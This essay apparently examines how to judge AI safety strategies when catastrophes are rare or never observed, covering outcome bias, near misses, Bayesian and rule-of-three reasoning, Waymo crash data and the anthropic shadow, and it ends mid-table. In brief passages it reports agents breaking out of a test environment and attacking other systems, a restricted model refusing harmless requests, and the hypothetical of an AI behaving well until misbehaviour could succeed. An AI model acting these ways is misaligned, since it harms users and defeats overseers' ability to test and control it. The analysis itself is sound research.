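# Evaluating AI safety strategies when outcomes are delayed, rare or never observed

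## Why the absence of disaster says little about a safety strategy

An AI safety strategy is any plan for lowering the chance of harm from artificial intelligence. It can be an alignment agenda, which is a line of research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It can also be a company policy on when to release a model and with what protections, or a single intervention such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. Researchers, companies and funders have to decide which strategies deserve their time and money. For the worst harms, they can learn very little about a strategy by checking whether the harm occurred.

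In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, no company had published a policy of this kind before. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone produce a biological weapon, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy and listed as successes better filters, similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and new laws that require developers to publish such frameworks. It did not list the absence of a catastrophe, although none of the kind the policy addresses had happened.

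*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists a series of incidents from later in 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. None of them was the mass-casualty disaster that the policy was meant to prevent, and that absence has at least four possible explanations. The policy may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along. The danger may also have been real and the policy too weak to stop it, in which case the world was lucky. Finally, the harm may still be to come.

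If the policy worked, there would be almost no evidence of it. Under the policy, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask a model and what the model answers. Suppose a classifier blocked a request and this prevented someone from killing people. The public would see no attack, and the company would see only another blocked request, which might look just like a student's.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares the fear of AI to a century of predicted catastrophes that never happened. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading inescapably for nuclear war. Such predictions have a poor record, which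 is a fair reason to start out skeptical of new ones. But like Anthropic's years without a disaster, that record doesn't show why the predicted disasters didn't happen. Morgenthau may have overrated the danger, deterrence may have worked, or a few crises may have ended well by luck.

People who have avoided disaster can find it hard to tell whether their strategy worked or they were lucky. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short essay, describes two imaginary civilizations, one that detects and deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. Both judge their strategy a success until an asteroid hits. If one hits the neglectful civilization, nobody there survives to record the failure, so the only surviving judgments of neglect are favorable. This selection effect applies only to disasters that kill the evaluators, and most AI accidents would not. The essay gives too little weight to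 the prepared civilization's log of deflected asteroids. Since both civilizations have counted zero impacts, only evidence of this kind can show which strategy is better.

The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) considers the possibility that harm has only been delayed. It describes a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before falling, and a fall that would have been minor could be catastrophic. Similarly, if a safety failure does more damage when the AI system is more powerful, and a safety measure delays the first failure until the system is more powerful, then the measure makes the expected result worse. The argument is valid, but it relies on the strong assumptions that failure is certain and that the delay has no other benefit. If engineers can use the delay to learn how to prevent the later failure, the measure may still be worthwhile.

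One can reject that argument and still accept that delayed harm looks the same as prevented harm until it occurs. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios could resemble the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes possible futures in which developers test their systems and make them safe enough to sell, but catastrophe still follows.

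An observation favors one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. A few years without a disaster are likely under all four explanations, so they do little to favor any of them. They do count against a danger that is severe, frequent and unchecked, but much of the worry about AI concerns dangers that are rare or still some way off.

### The preparedness paradox and the prevention paradox

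When no disaster happens, people tend to conclude that the danger was small. Effective preparation can strengthen this impression, an effect known as the preparedness paradox, because it limits the damage and so makes the danger look exaggerated and the preparation wasteful.

The usual example is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. Programmers put enormous effort into repairs, and the night passed quietly. Scientific American reported that disillusioned visitors to survivalist websites asked how media hype had fooled them, while officials involved in the repairs insisted that they had averted a real problem. The quiet night alone doesn't show which group was right. As a scholar quoted in Slate observed, people who succeed in avoiding a problem no longer have the evidence that they succeeded.

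The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterward. One critic of his work had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a false alarm. The predicted cancers did not come partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-destroying chemicals. Vaccination officials face the same difficulty. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of a 2013 polio campaign in Israel, quotes a public health physician saying that a single case of polio would have made it much easier to persuade people.

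The paradox means only that we can't infer from the absence of disaster that precautions were unnecessary. It doesn't show that they worked, since a safety team that achieved nothing can invoke it as easily as one that saved lives.

Many writers call this the "prevention paradox", a term that properly means something else. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it in the early 1980s for the fact that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Nearly everyone who fastens a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it, yet seat belts save many lives across a country. This happens because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In Rose's figures, younger mothers had more babies with Down's syndrome in total than older mothers did, because so many more of them were having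 children.

Rose's paradox describes how a benefit spreads over a population, and a health service can confirm the benefit by counting deaths. The preparedness paradox, unlike Rose's, is an error about evidence, and it does the most damage where there is no such population to count. The two are easy to mix up because both explain why prevention earns so little gratitude. The names add to the confusion, since the public health writer Simon Chapman, in *The paradox of prevention*, uses almost the same phrase as Rose for the observation that prevention succeeds when nothing happens.

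### Three ways an outcome can be missing

An outcome can come too late to guide the decision, happen too rarely for its frequency to be estimated by counting, or belong to a course of events that never took place. These problems need different remedies.

The simplest problem is delay, because evidence about a model can arrive after attention has moved to a newer one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, and the tests are too weak to show that it is high. It therefore supported a long trial in a working biology laboratory. Anthropic reports that the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

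Waiting to see what happens is also a poor way to evaluate safeguards against rare disasters. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, which chiefly concern chemical and biological weapons. Nobody can judge them by counting attacks, because a year without an AI-assisted biological attack is likely with or without them. Counting for long enough to learn something might mean waiting through some of the disasters they are meant to prevent.

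We can never observe what would have happened without a safety strategy, however long we wait. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its reported skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June the company released a more restricted version, Fable 5, which hands questions on sensitive subjects to an older model. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* that users complained almost immediately that Fable refused harmless requests. This drawback of the safeguards was visible within a day or so, but their benefit depends on the attacks that criminals would have carried out with an unrestricted Mythos, which nobody can observe.

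Medical researchers cannot see how treated patients would have fared without treatment, so they compare them with a similar untreated group. There are few such comparison groups in AI, and a successful policy may remove them. Anthropic counts it as a success that competitors adopted similar frameworks within months, but each company that does so leaves one fewer to compare with. Rose described the general problem in epidemiology, where researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease if everyone smoked the same amount. The quick adoption also doesn't show that Anthropic caused it, since the other companies might have written such policies anyway.

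All three gaps affect every kind of strategy, but to different degrees. An alignment agenda suffers most from lateness, because its real test comes when systems are far more capable than those its researchers can study, long after the money is spent. Browser developers can take credit for fixing a certain kind of crash because attackers have so often turned similar crashes into break-ins, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable history linking the flaws they study to catastrophes. It is also hard to tell what would have happened without alignment researchers' work. A commenter in the forum thread *The AI people have been right a lot* grants that the safety organization Redwood Research does interesting work on detecting and curbing rogue behavior, but suspects that any company wanting a reliable product would do it anyway.

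The main obstacle to judging a company's safety policy by its record is that catastrophes are rare, but the policy and the models it covers also keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, after a series of earlier versions. Over the same period, the models went from chat programs to agents that browse the web and run code. A record without catastrophes since 2023 therefore covers several policies applied to several kinds of system, and none of them has been in use for long.

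A single intervention usually has some immediate, visible result. An engineer can count the requests a filter blocks and check how many were harmless, but cannot observe whether a blocked request would otherwise have led to an attack.

### Judging by outcome and judging by process

Doctors faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) distinguished three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications and administration. Process is what the doctors do, such as taking a history, justifying a diagnosis and operating competently. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. For an AI company, structure would include a safety team with the authority to stop a release, and process would include testing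 a model before release and acting on the results.

Two traditions of evaluation follow from this division. Outcome-based evaluation judges a strategy by its results, while process-based evaluation judges it by how people chose it and carried it out, regardless of the results. In practice, process-based evaluation often considers structure too.

Outcome-based evaluation needs a result that matters, arrives before the decision, and occurs often enough to be counted. It also needs a comparison, because other causes affect results. Donabedian saw that medicine often fails to meet these conditions. Some outcomes take decades to appear. Doctors also often do not know how much success to expect, so he called for comparative studies under controlled conditions. In a later article, which Healthcare Economist quotes, he added that no one can tell from an outcome precisely what went wrong without examining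 the process that led to it.

Process-based evaluation can begin at once. It also gives some protection against outcome bias, the habit of rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Donabedian accepted that a physician who reasons well from a faulty laboratory report may still have performed well, if the assessor wants to judge the physician's reasoning. This approach requires a standard of good practice, grounds for believing that the standard leads to good results, and complete and honest records. Donabedian warned that an assessor working from thin records may grade the record-keeping instead of the care. In AI, the company usually keeps the records and writes the summary, and GovAI notes that the risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 still rely largely on self-reporting.

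The line between process and outcome is not sharp. Donabedian described a chain in which each intermediate end is the means to a further one, and much of Anthropic's review examines links in such a chain. The company had published policy commitments in the hope that they would force it to build safeguards, push competitors to do the same, and create agreement about when models become dangerous. The review found that the first two had happened but the third mostly had not. This kind of evaluation can reveal failures before a disaster occurs, but it cannot show that completing the chain would reduce deaths.

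Donabedian valued the study of process but held that outcomes remain the "ultimate validators" of medical care. Doctors trust a procedure largely because patients who received it did better. AI developers have few such results for the dangers that worry them most. Anthropic acknowledges that the science of model evaluation is not yet good enough to settle whether a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds. An assessor who confirms that the company ran all its tests has learned something about its conduct but little about how much protection those tests provide.

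## Judging a decision by how it turned out

Donabedian was willing to credit a physician who reasoned well from a faulty laboratory report. Most people find this hard to do once they know what happened to the patient. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to consider a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version of the story the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

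The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The physician had the same information in both versions, so the decision was equally good in both. Every student read both versions, spaced well apart. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterward whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

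The students may have imagined a physician who knew more than the story mentioned. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no one can know more than the odds. In one, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300.

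Another experiment asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose for them. The imaginary classmate bet on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. A win with the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it and a loss is a reason to switch, so the classmate, who always switched, made a more sensible choice after a loss. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A funder who backs whichever research team has had good results so far could make the same mistake.

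Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a habit of judging decisions by their results, which usually serves them well because bad results often come from bad decisions. Learning that a patient died may also make people focus on the arguments against operating, though the experiments only partly supported this explanation. A few participants seemed to regard luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

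Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each participant read only one version, which is closer to real life, where evaluators see only one outcome of a decision.

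The effect was large. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.36 points. Researchers often express such gaps as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The standard deviation here was about 1.25, so d was about 1.1. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.8 is large. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 1.1 would mean that a random reader of the success story rated the decision higher than a random reader of the failure story did about 78% of the time.

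Only 44 participants said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count. They still showed the bias, with a d of 0.64, although the group was so small that the plausible range runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Most people in this larger study thought it was proper to consider the result, whereas Baron and Hershey's students mostly said that outcomes should not count but were influenced by them anyway. The replication also used only one scenario. Every participant learned the result before rating the decision, so the study cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

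### Hindsight bias and blame

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was always likely once you know it happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a scenario ended and asked them to estimate the probability that others who did not know the ending would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

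Someone with hindsight bias might come to believe that the bypass operation had obviously been riskier than 8%, while someone with outcome bias can accept the 8% and still think less of the physician. Investigators of real accidents aren't given the correct probability, so the two errors can add up. An investigator overestimates how likely the accident looked beforehand, then also judges the decision more harshly because it ended badly.

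Hindsight bias has replicated well. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced it both by comparing people's judgments with their own earlier ones and by comparing people who knew the outcome with people who did not. But the bias does not affect every kind of judgment. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before.

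The evidence is weaker for moral judgments. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance results affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when the victim is an identified person. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the five studies and did not find the effect in its main preregistered analysis. Bazerman, who worked on both the original and the replication, states on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data, that he no longer stands by the 2010 paper's claims. He never had the raw data for any of the five studies. Baron and Hershey's result doesn't depend on the 2010 paper, but that paper can't be relied on as further support for it.

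A more recent experiment did find a modest effect on blame. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents and an investigation's findings, varying only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Forty participants chose a punitive recommendation in the mildest case, compared with 62 when the patient died. People with expertise in patient safety showed the same pattern less strongly, but there were only 41 of them.

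The participants also thought it was more important to investigate a mistake when it led to a death than when the same mistake did little or no harm. A hospital that followed this preference would look least closely at the mistakes that, by luck, hadn't seriously harmed anyone.

### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Tinsley, who studies how organizations respond to near misses, says that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, come after them. Near misses can help estimate risk, but only if someone recognizes them as warnings.

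Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, had students and NASA staff rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. The manager who escaped failure by luck was rated about as highly as the successful one, and both were rated higher than the manager whose mission failed. NASA staff made the same mistake as the students.

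In another experiment in the same work, everyone read the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that this group more often chose the riskier option. People in that group had not necessarily concluded from the near misses that failure was less likely, which could have made the choice reasonable. They felt safer at the same odds, so repeating the correct odds might not have helped.

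The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is safe there or that only the trees saved it.

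AI incidents are open to interpretation in the same way. After the OpenAI agents' breakout in 2026, one observer could be reassured that there were no mass casualties, while another could ask what the agents would have done with access to something more dangerous. The experiments suggest that an incident report that describes the more dangerous scenario will lead to more caution than one that only lists the damage.

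Management also seems to affect whether people recognize near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research at NASA in which people recognized them more often when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's significance.

### When a result is good evidence

An evaluator can still take results into account. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron themselves criticized research on the subject for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. They had already explained in their 1988 paper when judging this way is not a bias.

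An evaluator often knows less than the person who made the decision. Suppose a company saw alarming test results, kept them to itself and released the model anyway. Outsiders could not discover the fault from the published record, but a disaster would give them reason to suspect one. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators, which matters in AI because companies largely report on themselves. In the bypass experiment, the students were told everything the physician knew, so they had no such reason to consider the outcome.

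We can also learn about the odds from outcomes. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is some evidence that the deck contains many red cards. If you already know that half the cards are red, you learn nothing about the odds by drawing one. Most AI safety strategies are more like the unknown deck, because we don't already know their odds of success.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism relied on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Here, the fallacy would be to conclude that a decision was good because good decisions tend to end well and this one did. That reasoning is invalid as a proof, but a good outcome is still evidence of a good decision if bad decisions end well less often than good ones. Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence is.

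Suppose a safety strategy either halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%, or does nothing, and an evaluator considers the two equally likely. The chance of a quiet year is 99% if the strategy works and 98% if it doesn't. To update, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the strategy works by the ratio of these two chances, known as the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 1 × 1.01

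Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1% if a safety strategy works and 2% if it doesn't, and we start out 50% confident that it works. One year without a disaster raises that confidence to about 50.3%, and ten such years raise it to about 52.5%. A disaster in the first year would lower it from 50% to about 33%, because a disaster is half as likely if the strategy works.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a safety strategy works. If the yearly risk is 2%, even a useless strategy has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster. If a working strategy would halve that risk, an evaluator who began 50% confident that the strategy works would need about 68 disaster-free years after a single disaster to return to 50%.

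A disaster is therefore some evidence that the strategy failed, but not proof, because a strategy that works as intended still leaves a 1% chance of disaster every year. How confident an evaluator should be afterwards depends on what they already knew. Someone who had good independent grounds for being 90% confident in the strategy should still be about 82% confident after the disaster.

The more protection a company claims for its strategy, the more a disaster counts against that claim. If the strategy was supposed to cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.02% a year, one disaster should reduce belief that it works from 50% to about 1%. Ten years without a disaster would still be weak evidence, raising that belief from 50% to only about 55%.

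This calculation is about whether the strategy works, which is a separate question from whether choosing it was reasonable. A company that adopted a cheap strategy with an even chance of halving the risk may have decided well even if a disaster followed. The disaster counts against the decision only if it suggests that the company knew, or could easily have found out, that the odds were worse. There may still be reason to hold people accountable for results, because doing so changes how they behave.

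### Recording decisions in advance

Warnings about these biases don't seem to reduce them much. The students in Baron and Hershey's study showed outcome bias even though they rejected it in principle. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* summarizes one leading account, on which hindsight bias persists even when people know about it and try to resist it.

Baron and Hershey recommend going back over a bad decision from the point of view of the person who made it. There is some evidence that this helps. Salmen and colleagues asked people to estimate a probability with the outcome in mind, then to estimate it as if they did not know the outcome, and the second estimates were lower. The experiment did not test ratings of decisions, however. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer, Zhang, Gino and Bazerman, in which drawing attention to the decision makers'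 intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. Two of its authors also wrote the ethics paper that failed to replicate, so the finding needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

A more practical remedy is to write down the reasons and probabilities before the result is known. An AI company about to release a model might record its staff's estimate of a 1% chance of a serious misuse incident within a year, the tests behind that estimate, and the results that would have made them wait. If an incident then occurs, nobody has to rely on memories distorted by knowing the outcome. Outsiders who can see the record also have less need to use the result to guess what the company knew.

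In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang similarly suggest that organizations require AI developers to document several potential risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on. They intend this mainly to stop teams from considering only the dangers that come easily to mind. They do not test the proposal.

The evidence for such records is indirect. The memory experiments show a problem that a written record would solve, but they did not test whether keeping records improved organizations' later judgments. Records also do not eliminate outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students could see the 8% figure, a clearer record than most evaluators will ever get, and they still rated the physician lower when the patient died.

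To remove that bias, someone has to grade the decision without knowing how it turned out. This is difficult after a famous disaster, but much easier when the danger may take years to appear. When a company decides to release a model, an outside reviewer can grade the decision that same month, before there is any result that could influence the grade.

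## What a record without failures can prove

A single good outcome is weak evidence, but a long run of them limits how high the risk can be. Suppose every trial of a system has the same probability p of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

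p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.3%.

Suppose AI developers have released 20 generations of models without a catastrophe, and count each generation as one trial. The upper limit on the risk is still about 14% per generation. A risk that high would make a catastrophe more likely than not within the next five generations. Getting the limit below 1% would take about 300 generations without a catastrophe, or 75 years at four generations a year.

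The 14% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk could be zero, which fits a clean record better than any other value. The formula also doesn't give a 95% probability that the risk is below 14%. Calculating that probability would require some belief about the risk before the first trial, and the formula uses none.

### The driverless-car record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to meet this standard. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If driverless cars were really 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance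 of showing that they are safer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet probably passed 275 million in July.

Those miles also have to be free of deaths. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because it says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the national rate, we would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving.

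Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% fewer. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

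The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. According to Collision Repair Mag, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix. Austin's was 4% higher, but that figure comes from a much smaller sample, roughly 555,000 miles of Waymo driving.

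These results make a strong case that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. They don't cover freeways or snow, and they are weak evidence about other companies, few of which publish their mileage. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since they have no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars probably don't explain the whole benefit. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

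Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for each. The record is an average over past versions, and a new release has no miles of its own. The company relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether a release is ready.

### An even chance of another clean period

Aviation engineers faced a stricter version of the problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

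Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect from a program that has run for a time t0 without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of running for a further time t without failure is e^(−λt). They also needed a prior, meaning the observer's beliefs about λ before the test, and chose one that treats every rate from zero to infinity as equally likely. After the clean run, Bayes' theorem turns this flat prior into the distribution t0·e^(−λt0), which favors low rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives a simple result:

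chance of no failure for a further time t = t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy a little over three years ago, and no catastrophe of the kind it addresses has occurred since. By the formula, that record alone implies an even chance of another three years without one and about a one in four chance of another ten. Anyone who finds these odds absurdly low is objecting to the prior, and has some reason to. A flat prior over all rates puts almost all its weight on very high ones, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic. Another common way to express ignorance,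 a prior proportional to 1/λ, yields no usable prediction when there have been no failures.

An observer can also start with a more hopeful prior. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and testers have seen it run for 1,000. In one example, an observer who concludes that the program meets this requirement must, before the test, have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The 1,000 hours without failure raised that figure only to 50%, so the observer's confidence came almost entirely from the prior.

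A method's track record has similar limits. If a way of building systems has succeeded n times out of n, and we start with no idea how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 generations of AI models without a failure, the next generation has about a 95% chance of success, but the chance that the next 20 all succeed is only 51%.

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a parallel result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long the tests would take. If a system is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, waiting for one copy to fail would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward didn't shorten the tests enough. For one program whose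 failure rate had dropped steeply over six fixes, they calculated that testers would need to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system handles one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. AI developers can likewise run a model through a huge number of simulated tasks before release. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but noted that the main doubt is then whether testers can trust the simulation and the program that checks the answers. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the other evidence available, such as how its makers built it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that their 1993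 paper had set a fixed numerical limit.

### Why the assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this is doubtful even for ordinary software. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. A repair can introduce a new fault, and testers can gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it for a long time. AI models and their uses change so quickly that a cautious evaluator who started a new record after every major change would never have more than a few months of evidence.

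An evaluator who doesn't restart the count can badly underestimate a growing risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe doubles with each generation and reaches 25% in the twentieth. Because the early generations were so safe, there is still a 58% chance that all 20 pass without a catastrophe. The next generation then has a 50% chance of causing one, far above the formula's 14% limit. Conversely, if safeguards improve faster than the models become dangerous, the formula will overstate the next generation's risk.

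The 20 generations are also not independent trials. Successive models share much of their training data, training methods and safeguards, so whatever kept a flaw harmless in one model may well keep it harmless in the next. If the 20 generations carried only as much information as five independent trials, the limit would rise from 14% to 45%. Counting conversations instead of generations gives many more trials but doesn't solve the problem, because every conversation with a given model tests the same model. Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that the versions failed together more often than that, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

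Trials also have to resemble the situations that matter. If a model could cause a catastrophe only with access to a laboratory or a power grid, its clean record without that access is almost no evidence of how it would behave with access. A capable AI system, unlike aircraft software, might also behave well only until misbehavior could succeed. If it did, its record would stay clean until the stakes were high, and no number of earlier trials would distinguish it from a safe system.

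### Disasters that leave no observers

The imaginary civilization that ignored asteroids left nobody to record its failure. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued more generally that people who use the historical record to estimate the risks of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars will set them too low, because people can only observe histories that allowed them to exist.

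Suppose there was a 50% chance of a huge eruption in the past, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no eruption, and five would have an eruption and survivors. Only five of the 55 inhabited worlds, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. If nobody could survive an eruption, every inhabited world would have no eruption in its past, however high the risk. The same argument implies that 20 generations of AI without human extinction put no limit on the risk of extinction.

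In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias. An older story by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why the claim is wrong. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every shot misses. Although the prisoner could never have observed the shots hitting, the prisoner's survival still needs an explanation, and it is good evidence that the squad meant to miss. Likewise, survival is more likely if the risk is low, so survivors have some evidence that it is low.

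If each generation has a chance p of disaster, the chance of 20 clean generations is (1 − p)^20, whether a disaster would kill everyone or no one. The anthropic shadow appears only if one divides this by the chance that anyone survives, which treats survival as given instead of as something we learned. Christopher King's LessWrong post *Anthropically Blind* (2023) adds that this makes people inconsistent over time, because before the danger they would plan to treat survival as evidence of safety, and afterward they would refuse to.

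Philosophers still disagree about whether one's own existence can be evidence that a risk is low, but the arguments that it can are especially persuasive for AI. We were not around before ancient asteroid impacts to wonder whether our ancestors would survive. With AI, people were alive before the first of these models appeared and could have asked whether they would survive the next 20, so they learned something when they did.

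The practical importance of the dispute depends on how likely a disaster is to leave observers. If Thomas is right, the limit after 20 clean generations is 14% in every case. If the shadow argument is right, the limit rises as survival becomes less likely:

| Chance that a disaster leaves observers | 95% upper limit per generation |
|---|---|
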